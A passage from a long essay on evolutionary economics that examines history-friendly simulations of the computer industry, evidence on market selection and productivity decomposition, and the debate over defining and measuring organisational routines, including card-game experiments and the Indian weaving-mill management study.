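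Usselman concludes that the theory holds up remarkably well, though it explains neither the market nor the technology. The British merger is good evidence against the static theory, because bringing the right departments together did not give the new company IBM's ability to coordinate them. But British customers were also less interested in data processing, so the comparison can't distinguish the effects of weak routines from those of weak demand.

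Usselman's account also has a problem that he mentions only in passing. Mervin Kelly, a former research director of Bell Labs who advised IBM, likewise looked at which firms had the right capabilities. He predicted that General Electric and RCA would eventually dominate because they made components and had experience with electronic products. Usselman says Kelly overestimated the importance of components. That seems right in hindsight, but the theory did not identify beforehand which capabilities would matter most.

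Usselman also explains IBM's lead differently, by the better routines for the job that it started with. In the simulation, every firm starts with the same knowledge, and one gets ahead through luck in its budget or direction of research. Customer loyalty and profits then reinforce its lead. Both accounts end with IBM dominating mainframes, so its dominance doesn't show which is right.

### How hard is it to match one history?

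A model with many adjustable settings can match a single history by luck. Suppose a modeller wants to reproduce four events, each with an even chance of appearing in any run, independently of the others. One combination of settings in sixteen would then produce all four, so a modeller who tried fifty combinations would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

Malerba and colleagues assumed strong loyalty in mainframes because historians had described it, so their match is more impressive than one from settings chosen at random. But Windrum points out that they gave no data on how strong loyalty was in either market. Historians may also have inferred strong loyalty partly from IBM's long dominance. If so, the model's main explanation for that dominance was partly inferred from the dominance itself.

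The choice of events matters too. Windrum objects that the model follows IBM's history, and that the histories of Microsoft or Hewlett-Packard would have tested it differently. This objection is a little unfair, because IBM's dominance was a fact about the whole industry. Leaving out minicomputers seems more serious. New firms opened that market between the mainframe and personal computer eras, but the model goes straight from transistors to microprocessors.

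Windrum's most serious criticism is that the model gives up the open-ended search central to evolutionary theory. Its firms can't discover a third technology or change their direction of research, and the modellers set the limits of both technologies in advance. He concludes that the end point is "hard-wired from the outset".

He is right about search, since a model in which microprocessors arrive at a preset time can't explain why anyone invented them. But he treats the two technologies as two markets, one for mainframes and one for personal computers, whereas firms in the model can use microprocessors for both. The model also still has a selection rule, though he says it no longer needs one. It doesn't use the replicator equation, but profitable firms grow and failing ones close.

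Later runs show that the model's settings nearly guarantee a dominant firm but don't determine which one it will be. Capone and colleagues varied the number of firms trying to enter at the start from 6 to 100. One firm came to dominate mainframes every time, but it was not always one of the early firms. A newcomer using microprocessors took over more often when there were many early firms. Newcomers also had a better chance if the leader was still far from the limit of its technology, had a close rival, or had picked a direction that didn't suit its customers. Conditions when the newcomers began to sell were enough to predict which generation would win in 96 per cent of the runs analysed.

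The match between the simulations and history is also weak evidence against dynamic equilibrium theory. Malerba and colleagues acknowledge that a history-friendly model need not be evolutionary, and cite a 1993 model by Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald as a mainstream forerunner. Loyal customers would also help an IBM that maximised profit. To show that routines matter, the modellers would need to let the simulated firms optimise, keep everything else the same, and find that the simulations no longer reproduce the history.

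### Later models and the lack of forecasts

In their 2019 retrospective, Capone and colleagues answer some of these worries. They recommend examining individual runs as well as averages over many runs, and checking how much the results depend on the settings. They also argue that matching the history is only the first step, and that the main purpose is to test the logic of an explanation by changing its causes. The 2016 book includes the code for the computer, pharmaceutical and vertical-integration models, so other economists can check them.

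In *History-Friendly Modeling* (2021), Capone and Li report that 42 articles had used or discussed the method by the end of 2020. One of the more informative is by Thomas Brenner and Johann Peter Murmann, who modeled the synthetic dye industry before the First World War. Historians had several explanations for how German firms overtook British and French ones, and comparing them makes the model more useful than one that only confirms a single explanation. In the model, Germany's responsive universities mattered more than its firms' existing skills or its late adoption of patents.

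Other economists have applied the method to Cisco's expansion from routers into network switches, Chrysler's early success with minivans and the rise of Chinese phone makers. Capone and Li accept that staying close to one history makes a model less general, but they think common mechanisms can emerge from many such models. If economists could use one model to reproduce both IBM's dominance and the lack of a dominant drug company, changing only conditions they had measured, it would be much harder to attribute the model's match with history to the choice of settings.

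Neither the 2019 retrospective nor Capone and Li's review reports a history-friendly model that predicted a real event outside the history its builders set out to match. The models have produced surprises, such as that less loyal customers can make a market more concentrated, but these are findings about how the models behave. The modellers could have run a simple test by keeping the standard settings, adding the technology and customers of the minicomputer era, and checking whether the mainframe leader entered late and failed to dominate.

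## How strongly do markets select among firms?

Unproductive firms close more often than productive ones, but among the firms that stay open, the productive ones grow only slightly faster. Much of the improvement in an industry's productivity takes place inside surviving firms and factories. Firms differ as widely as Nelson and Winter's theory leads one to expect, but the growth of better firms at the expense of worse ones explains less of this improvement than the theory suggests.

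### How far apart firms are

The usual measure of productivity is total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials, so a factory doesn't score higher merely because it has more machines. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, defined as narrowly as saw-blade making, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above 5 in China and India, and Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish industries. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (2023) describes figures the American government has published since 2019, which also show large gaps.

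Static theory gives no reason to expect plants making the same product to differ this much in productivity. Suppose 100 dollars' worth of inputs makes 192 saw blades in one plant and 100 in another, so a blade costs 52 cents in the first and a dollar in the second. At a price below a dollar, the second plant loses money. At a higher price, the first plant earns so much that it has a strong incentive to expand until the price falls. The theory also assumes that the second plant's owner already knows the better technique and can switch to it.

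Some of the gap is measurement error. Total factor productivity, like the Solow residual, picks up differences in workers' training. Fox and Smeets accounted for workers' schooling and experience, and most of the gap remained. Prices also affect the measure, because most data record a plant's revenue but not how many units it made. According to Syverson, correcting for this widens the gap, because efficient plants tend to charge less.

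The differences also last, but they fade. By Syverson's figures, a plant that is 20 per cent above its industry's average this year will on average be 12 to 16 per cent above it next year. If leads keep fading at about that rate, selection has little time to work. If the profitable firm in the first section's example lost 30 per cent of its growth advantage a year, its share would level off at about 58 per cent instead of reaching 87 per cent after twenty years. These figures probably overstate how fast leads fade, since errors in the data also make leads seem to fade, and studies that follow plants' ranks find that those near the top tend to stay there.

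### Splitting up a rise in productivity

To measure selection, economists divide the change in an industry's average productivity into parts. Let $s_i$ be firm $i$'s share of the industry at the start, $p_i$ its productivity and $P$ the industry average. For firms present throughout, the change in the average is

$$\sum s_i\,\Delta p_i \;+\; \sum (p_i - P)\,\Delta s_i \;+\; \sum \Delta p_i\,\Delta s_i .$$

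The first sum is the change within firms, with shares held at their starting values. The second is the shift of business between firms, and it is positive if firms that were above average at the start gain share. The third, called the cross term, is positive if the firms that improve most also gain share.

Suppose two firms have equal market shares and productivities of 100 and 120, so the share-weighted average is 110. Later their shares are 0.4 and 0.6 and their productivities are 105 and 126, so the average is 117.6.

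| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Within firms | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 | 5.5 |
| Between firms | (−10) × (−0.1) + 10 × 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Cross term | 5 × (−0.1) + 6 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 7.6 |

Both firms improved by 5 per cent, which accounts for 5.5 of the 7.6 points. The between term is closest to the replicator equation, because it would be positive even if neither firm had changed what it did.

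Entry and exit have their own terms. If the weaker firm had closed and a new firm with a productivity of 130 had taken over its half of the market, while the stronger firm stayed the same, the average would have risen by 15 points. Because each term is weighted by that half share, entry contributes 10 points, as the new firm is 20 points above the old average, and exit contributes 5, as the closed firm was 10 points below it.

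### What happened in American factories

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth. Lessons from Microeconomic Evidence*, applied this method to plants in the American census of manufactures. Total factor productivity in the average industry rose by about 10 per cent between 1977 and 1987. They decomposed this growth in two ways, first using the plants' starting shares and then using the average of their starting and final shares, which absorbs the cross term into the other terms.

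| Part of the growth | Starting shares | Average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Within surviving plants | 48% | 65% |
| Between surviving plants | −8% | 10% |
| Cross term | 34% | – |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

The two columns differ partly because of measurement error. If a plant overstates its output in 1987, it appears to have grown and become more productive. That inflates the cross term and makes the change within plants look too small. Averaging the shares reduces the error, but it also counts some real shifts in share between plants as improvement within them.

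The choice of measure matters as much. When Foster and colleagues looked at output per hour and weighted plants by hours worked, the within part was 77 per cent and the cross term was negative. Plants that raised output per hour often did so while cutting jobs. In steel, small mills that melt scrap were displacing the old integrated works. The average worker's plant shrank from 7,000 employees in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985, and large productivity gains followed. Because a plant can improve a great deal while shrinking, the growth of good plants is a poor guide to the spread of good methods.

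Entry and exit contribute about a quarter of productivity growth however it is calculated. Foster and colleagues treat this as their firmest evidence that reallocation matters, but it is weaker evidence of selection than it seems. The plants that closed had made 22 per cent of output in 1977, and the plants that opened made 21 per cent in 1987, so even random closures would have given entry and exit about a fifth of the growth. In 1977 the closing plants were only about 4 per cent less productive than the survivors. Because they made about a fifth of output, that gap accounts for less than 1 of the 10 percentage points of growth.

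The data are also recorded by plant, so when a company closes an old plant and opens a new one, the change counts as an exit and an entry even though the firm survives. This matters most in retail. In a 2006 study of American retailing in the 1990s, the same three economists found that nearly all the growth in output per worker came from new stores replacing old ones, and that many of the new stores belonged to large national chains.

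Results vary a good deal by period and country. In the earlier studies that Foster and colleagues review, changes within plants account for 23 to 100 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity. Shifts in activity between plants, closures and openings account for a larger share in recessions.

The small between term is surprising when plants differ so much. If a firm's growth rate rises in proportion to its lead in productivity, selection raises the industry average each year by

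$$b \times \text{variance of productivity},$$

where $b$ is the extra growth per unit of lead. Suppose a plant that is 10 per cent more productive than average grows 1 percentage point a year faster, so $b$ is 0.1. With a bell-shaped spread as wide as the one Syverson reports, selection would add about 0.6 points a year. Actual productivity growth from all causes was about 1 point a year, and the between term came to somewhere between −0.8 and 1 point for the whole decade. Fading leads explain some of the shortfall, but selection among surviving plants must have been weak.

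### Efficient plants and profitable plants

Selection may look weak because economists have measured the wrong trait. Suppose one concrete plant makes 120 tons from the same inputs that a second plant needs to make 100. The first sells its concrete for 9 dollars a ton, while the second is next to a large building site and gets 12. The first is more efficient, but the second takes in 1,200 dollars to the first one's 1,080. The second would look more productive in revenue data, and it is also more likely to survive.

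In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated efficiency from demand by studying eleven fairly uniform American products, including concrete, bread and plywood, for which the census records quantities as well as revenue. Plants that produced more from the same inputs charged lower prices. Both efficiency and strong demand helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. New plants also charged less than old ones, so studies based on revenue had understated how efficient new plants were and how much they added to productivity growth.

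Marcela Eslava, John Haltiwanger and Nicolás Urdaneta reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about the growth of Colombian factories, where the appeal of a factory's products explained more of its size than its technical efficiency did. These findings are consistent with the evolutionary theory, which holds that firms grow when their routines earn more. But routines that earn more need not be better at turning inputs into goods, so a market can select strongly for profit and only weakly for efficiency.

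### Do the better firms grow?

The theory usually links efficiency to growth through profit. Efficient firms earn more, and because outside finance is hard to get, they can invest more and expand. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) tested both steps on large samples of French and Italian industrial firms. More efficient firms did earn higher profits for years, but productivity and profitability were at most weakly related to growth across industries in both countries.

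Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, found much the same in manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts in share between firms, and large firms accounted for most of that improvement. Productivity had a weak effect on firms' growth in all four countries, though the effect was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. These results are more credible because Giovanni Dosi is one of the evolutionary theory's leading advocates.

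Dosi and colleagues also found that a change in a firm's relative productivity affects its growth more than the level does. In the replicator equation, growth depends on the level, so a firm that stays 20 per cent more productive than its rivals should gain share every year. In many dynamic equilibrium models, by contrast, each firm has a most profitable size, perhaps because it must cut its price to sell more. A firm that becomes more productive grows to its new best size and then stops. Foster, Grim and colleagues list this, along with the cost of adjusting inputs, among the standard explanations for why the most productive firm doesn't take over its industry.

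On this point the evidence favours dynamic equilibrium theory over the simplest evolutionary model, but the test is imperfect. If a firm gets a rush of orders and hires nobody, its sales and its output per worker both rise. Productivity and size would then rise together without either causing the other.

### What defenders of the theory can reply

One reply is that selection is slow, so its effects appear in how large firms have become but hardly at all in one year's growth. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's figures give this some support. In 1977, the higher productivity of larger plants raised the average industry's total factor productivity about 5 per cent above the simple average of its plants. By 1987 the difference was about 6 per cent. For output per hour, the difference grew from about 12 to 16 per cent over the same period. Past selection could have produced this pattern, but economies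 of scale could also have produced it by making larger plants more productive.

Studies of growth also leave out the firms that close. If a market has ten strong firms and ten weak ones of equal size, and half of the weak firms close while all the remaining firms grow at the same rate, the strong firms' share rises from half to two thirds. A study of only the survivors would find no link between strength and growth. Something similar happens among young American plants. Among those that opened between 1972 and 1977, the plants that closed within the next ten years had started with output per hour about 17 per cent below that of established plants, while the survivors had started about 6 per cent below. However, the difference in total factor productivity between the two groups was not statistically significant.

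Bottazzi and colleagues found that profitable firms hardly grew faster either, which makes it harder to defend the theory by arguing that selection works mainly through profit and finance. Unlike the firms in Nelson and Winter's growth model, real firms need not reinvest their profits, and managers who are content with acceptable results may not want a bigger firm. Satisficing, one of the theory's own ideas, could thus explain why selection is weak. That would undermine much of the theory's explanation of how industries improve, though not its explanation of how firms behave.

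Nelson doesn't see improvement within firms as a problem for the theory, because he expects better practices to spread mainly by adoption. But these data show the same rise in a firm's productivity whether its managers searched after a bad year, copied a rival or calculated that a new machine would pay. So the within-firm part of productivity growth, usually the largest, can't count as evidence for the evolutionary theory until somebody finds out how the firms improved.

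The timing of entry offers better support. Lucia Foster and co-authors reported in 2021 that when many new firms enter an American industry, the spread of productivity widens and growth slows for a few years. Then the spread narrows and growth picks up, especially in high-technology industries. This fits a process in which newcomers try different methods and the worse ones later disappear or get replaced, but the same pattern could also arise if entrants gradually learn how good they are.

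Selection has also weakened over time in the United States. In 2020 Ryan Decker and co-authors found that firms' hiring had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s, which slowed the movement of workers to more productive firms. In 2023 Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attributed the broader decline in business dynamism mainly to knowledge spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Their model assumes that firms optimise, but the mechanism they point to is imitation.

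## What is a routine, and can one be measured?

Researchers can record what people in an organisation repeatedly do and score its management practices, but they don't agree on what counts as one routine or when a routine has changed. Most productivity growth takes place inside firms, and the evolutionary theory attributes it to better routines, but nobody can check that without first identifying the routines.

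### One refund desk, four definitions

Suppose a shop's manual tells clerks to inspect every returned item before refunding the customer, but the clerks inspect only items that cost more than 50 dollars and refund the rest immediately. In January, 60 of 100 returned items cost more than 50 dollars. In July, after a sale of cheap goods, only 20 of 100 do. Whether the shop's refund routine has changed depends on how "routine" is defined.

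| What a routine is | What an observer would record | January | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring behaviour | Share of returns that clerks inspect | 60% | 20% |
| A written procedure | Share that the manual says to inspect | 100% | 100% |
| A disposition to act | The rule that clerks follow | Inspect above 50 dollars | Inspect above 50 dollars |
| An idea and its performances | What staff think a refund involves, and each refund they make | Both | Both |

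The written procedure is the easiest to find, but it may not describe what anyone does. Winter calls it the nominal routine and the repetitive pattern of behaviour the true one. He notes that people often use "standard operating procedure" as a joke about the usual mess.

Hodgson (2004), in *The Concept of a Routine*, argues that a routine is an organisation's capacity to act in a certain way when something triggers it, rather than the behaviour itself. A firm that works from nine to five doesn't lose its routines overnight and regain them in the morning. Hodgson takes the argument from Aristotle, who criticised philosophers for holding that a thing has the capacity to act only while it is acting. By their reasoning, a builder would lose his skill whenever he stopped building, and nobody could explain how he recovered it. Hodgson also finds that Nelson and Winter's 1982 book uses the word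 in both senses, comparing a routine to a computer program but also calling it a pattern of activity, which is more like the program's output.

Hodgson's definition of a routine as a disposition suits the evolutionary theory best. In the workshop example from the second section, two owners both made 100 units a day, one by calculation and the other by habit. An observer who looked only at behaviour would say they had the same routine, though only one would adjust when rents rose. The drawback is that a disposition can be observed only when something triggers it. If no customer has ever returned a 5,000-dollar watch, an observer can't know how the shop would handle the return, and the clerks may not know either.

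Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, who study organisations, proposed in 2003 that a routine has two aspects: the general idea people have of it, which they call ostensive, and its performances by particular people at particular times. A clerk may think a refund means giving the money back unless something looks wrong, while her supervisor thinks it means inspecting the item and then paying. If the clerk refunds an expensive coat without looking at it because the queue is long, and her colleagues start doing the same, their performances will gradually change the general idea. This definition helps researchers study how routines change from within, but it makes routines harder to count, because each member of staff may have a different idea of the routine and no two performances are quite alike.

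In 1996, the organisation theorist Michael Cohen, with Winter and others, defined a routine as a capability for repeated performance that an organisation has learned "in response to selective pressures". Hodgson calls this definition useful, but it has a different fault. If a pattern counts as a routine only when selective pressures have produced it, no evidence could ever show that selection doesn't shape routines.

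### Watching a routine form in a card game

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, studied routines in a laboratory by having pairs of people play a card game. The game uses the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on the board, two face up and two face down. One face-up card is on a spot called the target. The partners must work together to get the red two onto the target.

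The two players take turns, and on each turn a player either passes or swaps the card in hand for one on the board. One player may swap with the card on the target only if the new card has the same colour, and the other only if it has the same number. Neither can see the other's card. To get from the black four to the red two on the target, the pair can change the colour first, going through the red four, or the number first, going through the black two. Which way is quicker depends on where the cards are.

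Cohen and Bacdayan looked for the features people usually associate with organisational routines. With practice, pairs of players became faster and more reliable and repeated the same sequences of moves. They also sometimes used a familiar sequence in a hand where it was a poor choice.

The experiment also tested how the players remembered these patterns. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts from procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. Procedural memory fades slowly, but it is hard to put into words and transfers poorly to new situations. If the players had understood the logic of the game, they should have coped easily with a version that had the same logic but looked different, such as one with the colours exchanged so that the goal was the black two. But the speed that pairs had gained through practice depended on the particular form of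 the problem, as we would expect if they had stored their moves as a skill.

This result is good evidence about how people store practised moves, but it doesn't show that they fail to optimise once we count the effort of thinking. Winter considers it the most fundamental of the many experimental challenges to the theory that people choose rationally, because a rational player would treat two versions of the same problem alike. That claim is too strong, since a player who understood the logic perfectly might still need a few seconds to translate each move into the new version.

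In *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, Egidi (1994) repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, each of which played the same 40 hands on a computer that recorded every move. The six cards can be arranged in 720 ways, too many for players to memorise a sequence of moves for each one. Egidi concluded that each player instead learns a few simple rules such as "if this is the situation, do that". The pair's sequence of moves comes from the two sets of rules working together, and neither player has the whole sequence in mind. The players therefore store less than the full pattern an observer sees.

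In a later experiment, Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, trained one group on hands that favoured changing the colour first and another on hands that favoured changing the number first. When both groups then played the same hands, many players kept to the strategy they had learned, even where the other was quicker. This fits the theory's claim that what an organisation does depends on its history as well as its present circumstances.

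It is less clear that the game captures anything specific to organisations. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2021) used a single-player version at an Italian music festival to study the same kind of habit. If one person can get stuck in a routine alone, part of what the original experiment measured was individual habit. Organisational routines also have to persist after the people who perform them leave, and an experiment that keeps the same pairs together can't test whether they do.

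### Do routines leave out individuals?

Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, attacked the whole concept, complaining that other writers had defined routines as anything from "ways of doing things" to "grammars of action". Nelson and Winter's own definition included rules of thumb, the organisation's memory, and the truce by which staff and managers put up with the existing division of work, so a routine in this sense is hard to distinguish from the organisation itself.

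They also thought that nobody had measured routines properly, and that one well-known attempt had measured economies of scale instead. In a 2009 blog post, *One More Ill-Defined, Un-Measured (?) Core Construct*, Foss was still asking whether anyone knew of a scale for measuring routines. A reader recommended a study of a customer support centre by Pentland and Henry Rueter.

Another complaint was that the theory doesn't explain where routines come from. Winter had admitted in 2003 that the question "deserves vastly more attention". Felin and Foss argued that saying firms tend to do what they did before doesn't answer it, because that doesn't explain why they did it the first time.

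Felin and Foss's main objection was that research on routines ignores individuals. If one laboratory makes more discoveries than its rivals, its routines may be better, or talented scientists may prefer to work there. They compare this to research on schools, where early studies credited schools with differences that later turned out to come mostly from the pupils' own abilities.

Abell, Felin and Foss (2007) developed this objection in *Building Micro-Foundations for the Routines, Capabilities, and Performance Links*. They accept that "routine" is convenient shorthand for a complicated pattern of individual actions, but deny that anything at the level of the firm can have effects except through individuals. Suppose firms with a strong culture perform better. The culture may assure employees that the firm will reward them for learning skills that are useless elsewhere, or it may just help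 them coordinate. A manager who knows only that culture and performance go together can't tell what to change.

Winter replied that the 1982 book had a chapter on individual habits and skills, which the critics had never engaged with. He thought the card game supplied the missing link between individual memory and group performance. He also argued that economists know much less about how large organisations behave than about how individuals do, so large organisations deserve more of their attention. But he conceded that explaining how people's skills come to fit together in a complex organisation is much harder than explaining how an existing routine keeps going.

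Hodgson (2011), in *The Mirage of Microfoundations*, argued that individuals alone can't explain an organisation, because it also consists of relations between them. The same clerks and supervisor would handle refunds differently if every payment needed the supervisor's approval. He also asked why, if explanations must go down to a lower level, they should stop at individuals and not continue to brain cells and atoms. He and the economist Thorbjørn Knudsen also asked the critics what causes individuals' intentions. Pentland defended the foundations as solid on more practical grounds, pointing to detailed studies of what people actually do.

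Felin and Foss (2011), in *The (proper) microfoundations of routines and capabilities*, answered that these replies only reinforced their points, and still complained that the concept was unclear. Felin, Foss and colleagues (2012) took a milder position in *Microfoundations of Routines and Capabilities*. They said that routines consist of individuals, the processes through which they interact, and the structure of the organisation. They also granted that collective concepts can be part of an explanation, and described Feldman and Pentland's definition as widely accepted.

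By then the two sides had little left to dispute philosophically, since both wanted explanations that included individuals and the relations between them. The example of the talented scientists is harder to dismiss. A researcher who credits a firm's success to its routines needs to show that the success didn't come from the people who happened to work there.

The complaint about definitions is also still partly valid. Clear definitions now exist, but whether the shop's routine changed in July still depends on which one is used. On origins, the card game shows how two people can develop a simple routine without planning it. Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012), in *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, went further with a simulation in which routines form as people remember how to do tasks, what needs doing and who can do it. Nobody has shown in similar detail how the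 routines of a real company with thousands of employees arose. The complaint about measurement has weakened the most, because companies' computers now record much of what their employees do.

### Reading routines from event logs

An event log lists the steps that a computer system has recorded, with the time of each step and the case it belongs to. In the shop, each refund would be a case. Researchers can treat each case as a sequence of steps and compare two sequences by counting the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other.

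When refunding an expensive item, the clerk checks the receipt, inspects the item and pays. For a cheap item, the clerk skips the inspection. In January, 60 per cent of refunds include an inspection, so two refunds picked at random differ by an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 steps. In July, 20 per cent do, and the average falls to 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 steps. By this measure, refunds vary a third less in July, though the clerks are following the same rule.

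If the log also includes prices, the researcher can sort the refunds by price and find the rule. So researchers can learn about dispositions as well as behaviour from event logs, as long as the logs record what people were responding to.

In 1994, Pentland and Rueter studied support calls that varied so much that most observers would not have called the work routine. But the employees combined a limited set of moves in regular ways, much as speakers build countless sentences from a few rules of grammar. Pentland, Thorvald Hærem and Derek Hillison later studied invoice processing in four Norwegian organisations that used the same software. Even this simple task produced hundreds of different sequences of steps, and the mix changed over several months. An observer could therefore find hundreds of routines in one invoice office, or perhaps only one, depending on whether they count each sequence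 or look for the underlying rules.

Companies now do this kind of analysis themselves with process mining software, which draws a diagram of a process from its event log. They mostly use it to find delays and departures from the official procedure, so it is a practical way to compare the official routine with the actual one.

Process mining can also miscount events. Suppose a customer returns three items and gets a single payment. The payment appears three times if the analyst treats each item as a case, but only once if each customer is a case. In 2024 Alessandro Berti and co-authors published a new version of a data standard that lets one event be linked to several things, such as three items and one customer. This prevents the repeated counting, but an analyst still has to decide where the refund routine ends and the routine for restocking shelves begins.

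Logs also omit whatever happens away from the computer. The shop's log may show that a clerk inspected a kettle, but not how she could tell that the customer had dropped it. Nelson and Winter thought that much of the knowledge in routines is tacit, as hers is.

### Scoring management practices

Economists have also tried to measure firms' practices by asking managers about them. In 2007 Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published a survey of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers asked plant managers open questions about 18 practices, such as how they tracked production and what they did about poor performers, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing. When a second interviewer called a different plant manager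 at 64 of the firms, the two scores correlated at about 0.73. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

The US Census Bureau used a simpler questionnaire to survey about 35,000 factories. In a 2019 analysis, Bloom and his co-authors found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the differences in productivity between factories, roughly as much as research spending or workers' skills. They also found that about 40 per cent of the variation in practices was between factories of the same firm. This complicates a theory in which markets select among firms, because a firm that grows may expand its badly run factories as well as its well-run ones.

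By 2024 Daniela Scur and many co-authors had compared similar surveys from many countries and again found that practices varied widely and that better scores were associated with better performance.

These surveys measure something useful, but not quite what Nelson and Winter meant by routines. Two shops could both score 4 for tracking performance and still handle refunds in completely different ways. The scale also ranks practices from bad to good, while a routine is whatever a particular firm does regularly. If economists score a practice highly because successful firms use it, they should expect high scores to go with success. The surveys come closest to what Nelson called habits of looking for improvements, because many of the questions ask how managers notice problems and what they do next.

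A high score might also result from success. A profitable firm can afford better managers, and they may prefer to work there. Researchers can rule this out with an experiment but not with a survey.

### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts reported such an experiment in 2013. They randomly chose which of 17 firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai would get extensive help from a consulting company. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant in the experiment. They then spent four more months helping managers introduce better practices in 14 plants, while 6 control plants got only the diagnosis.

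The consultants tracked 38 practices, such as recording defects every day and keeping a log of machine breakdowns. This came closer to measuring routines than a telephone survey does, because the consultants could see what people in the plant did. The share of these practices in use rose by about 38 percentage points in the treated plants and by about 12 in the control plants. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and the economists estimated that each plant gained roughly 300,000 dollars a year in profit. Within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

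Random assignment largely overcomes Felin and Foss's objection about talented people. Only chance could have made the firms that got help better to begin with, and mostly the same people worked there afterwards, but they worked differently. The sample was small, but this is still better evidence that practices matter in themselves than any of the philosophical replies.

The experiment also provides some evidence of which alternatives the managers knew about, which the first section found missing from data on prices and output. The owners had often never heard of the less common practices. They knew about others, such as systematic quality control, but wrongly believed that these would be unprofitable. Static theory can't easily account for this. A theorist who assumes optimisation could say that the owners made the best choice given their beliefs, but would then have to explain why such costly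 mistakes lasted for years.

The economists went back nine years after the experiment. According to their 2020 report, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more than the control plants. Practices that were already common in the industry lasted better than unusual ones. Many practices had also spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms.

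If the treated plants lost practices at a steady rate, they lost about 7 per cent of them a year. Plants' leads in productivity fade by 20 to 40 per cent a year on Syverson's figures, so practices seem to last much longer than those leads. This supports the theory's claim that routines persist. The comparison is rough, because Syverson's figures probably overstate how fast leads fade. Practices that consultants introduce may also be less durable than ones a firm develops itself.

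The most common explanations for dropping a practice were that the plant manager had left and that the directors had no time for it. This gives Felin and Foss some support, because a practice that disappears with one manager was never fully a property of the organisation. Hodgson retells a story about the opposite case, in which a routine continued after its purpose was forgotten. An expert studying film of motorised gun crews in the Second World War noticed that they paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier recognised the pause as the time crews had once needed to hold the horses.

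### What the theory loses without a count

In Nelson and Winter's simulations, the computer records which technique every firm uses. A researcher can therefore measure how common each technique is and tell whether it spread because its users grew or because other firms copied it. An economist can't do either with only data on real firms' output, inputs and profits.

Without an agreed way to identify routines, the claim that they persist also makes no predictions, because a defender can fit it to any observation. If the shop inspects fewer returns in July, the defender can say the clerks are still following the same rule. If the clerks raise the limit to 100 dollars, the defender can say the shop still has the same routine for setting limits.

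Users of the theory can avoid this by naming the practice in advance and saying what would count as dropping it, as the economists in India did. They could then follow a practice such as keeping daily defect records through a whole industry and measure how much of its spread came from the growth of firms that used it. The result would hold for that practice in that industry, but it would not establish that markets select among routines in general, which was the claim that made the theory a rival to static theory.

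## Do routines pass from one firm to another?

New firms often resemble the firms their founders used to work for, and they tend to survive longer if those firms were doing well. It is much harder to show that the founders copied a routine, because people, clients and reputations move between firms too.

The evolutionary theory needs copying to explain how good firms grow, but it also needs firms to copy one another. If weak firms close and nobody copies the strong ones, an industry can at best end up with the methods its best firms already had. Improvements build on one another across an industry only if firms copy what worked elsewhere and then change it again.

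### What heredity requires

Suppose a clerk leaves the shop in the previous section, opens her own, and inspects returned items only if they cost more than 50 dollars. Her shop has inherited this rule if the rule resembles the old shop's and she uses it because the old shop did. If both shops took the rule from the same trade magazine, neither inherited it from the other. For selection to act on the rule, the rule must also affect how well her shop does. Copying the old shop's green walls, for example, would probably make no difference to sales.

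Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, add the condition that copying must leave two instances of a routine where there was one. If every clerk who understands refunds leaves with the founder, and the old shop can no longer process refunds, the routine has moved rather than been copied.

They also separate what firms copy from what competes. A routine is a replicator, meaning something that others can copy. A firm is an interactor, the philosopher of biology David Hull's term for a unit that faces its environment as a whole and whose success determines how often its replicators get copied. This distinction settles whether markets select firms or routines. Markets select among firms, and that changes how common each routine is.

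The distinction also explains why Hodgson and Knudsen don't usually count a team inside a firm as an interactor. An interactor's fate must be largely independent of anything outside it, but a production team usually breaks up when its company goes bankrupt. An employee's personal habits survive the bankruptcy, so they are not part of the firm in this sense. This makes the evidence from new firms harder to interpret, because a founder may bring her own habits but none of her old firm's routines.

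Hodgson and Knudsen accept that firms copy routines much less faithfully than cells copy genes. An imitator sees what people do but not the dispositions behind it, so it may copy accidental features and miss important ones. Buying a firm doesn't guarantee acquiring its routines, since they seldom survive a merger intact. Because copying works through behaviour, firms can also pass on changes they made during their lives, which is why Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian. Dollimore (2006), in *Darwinian Evolutionary Ideas in Business Economics and Organization Studies*, argues that the theory is Darwinian because it relies on variation, inheritance and selection. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the copies are good enough for selection to work on.

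### Car makers and their offspring

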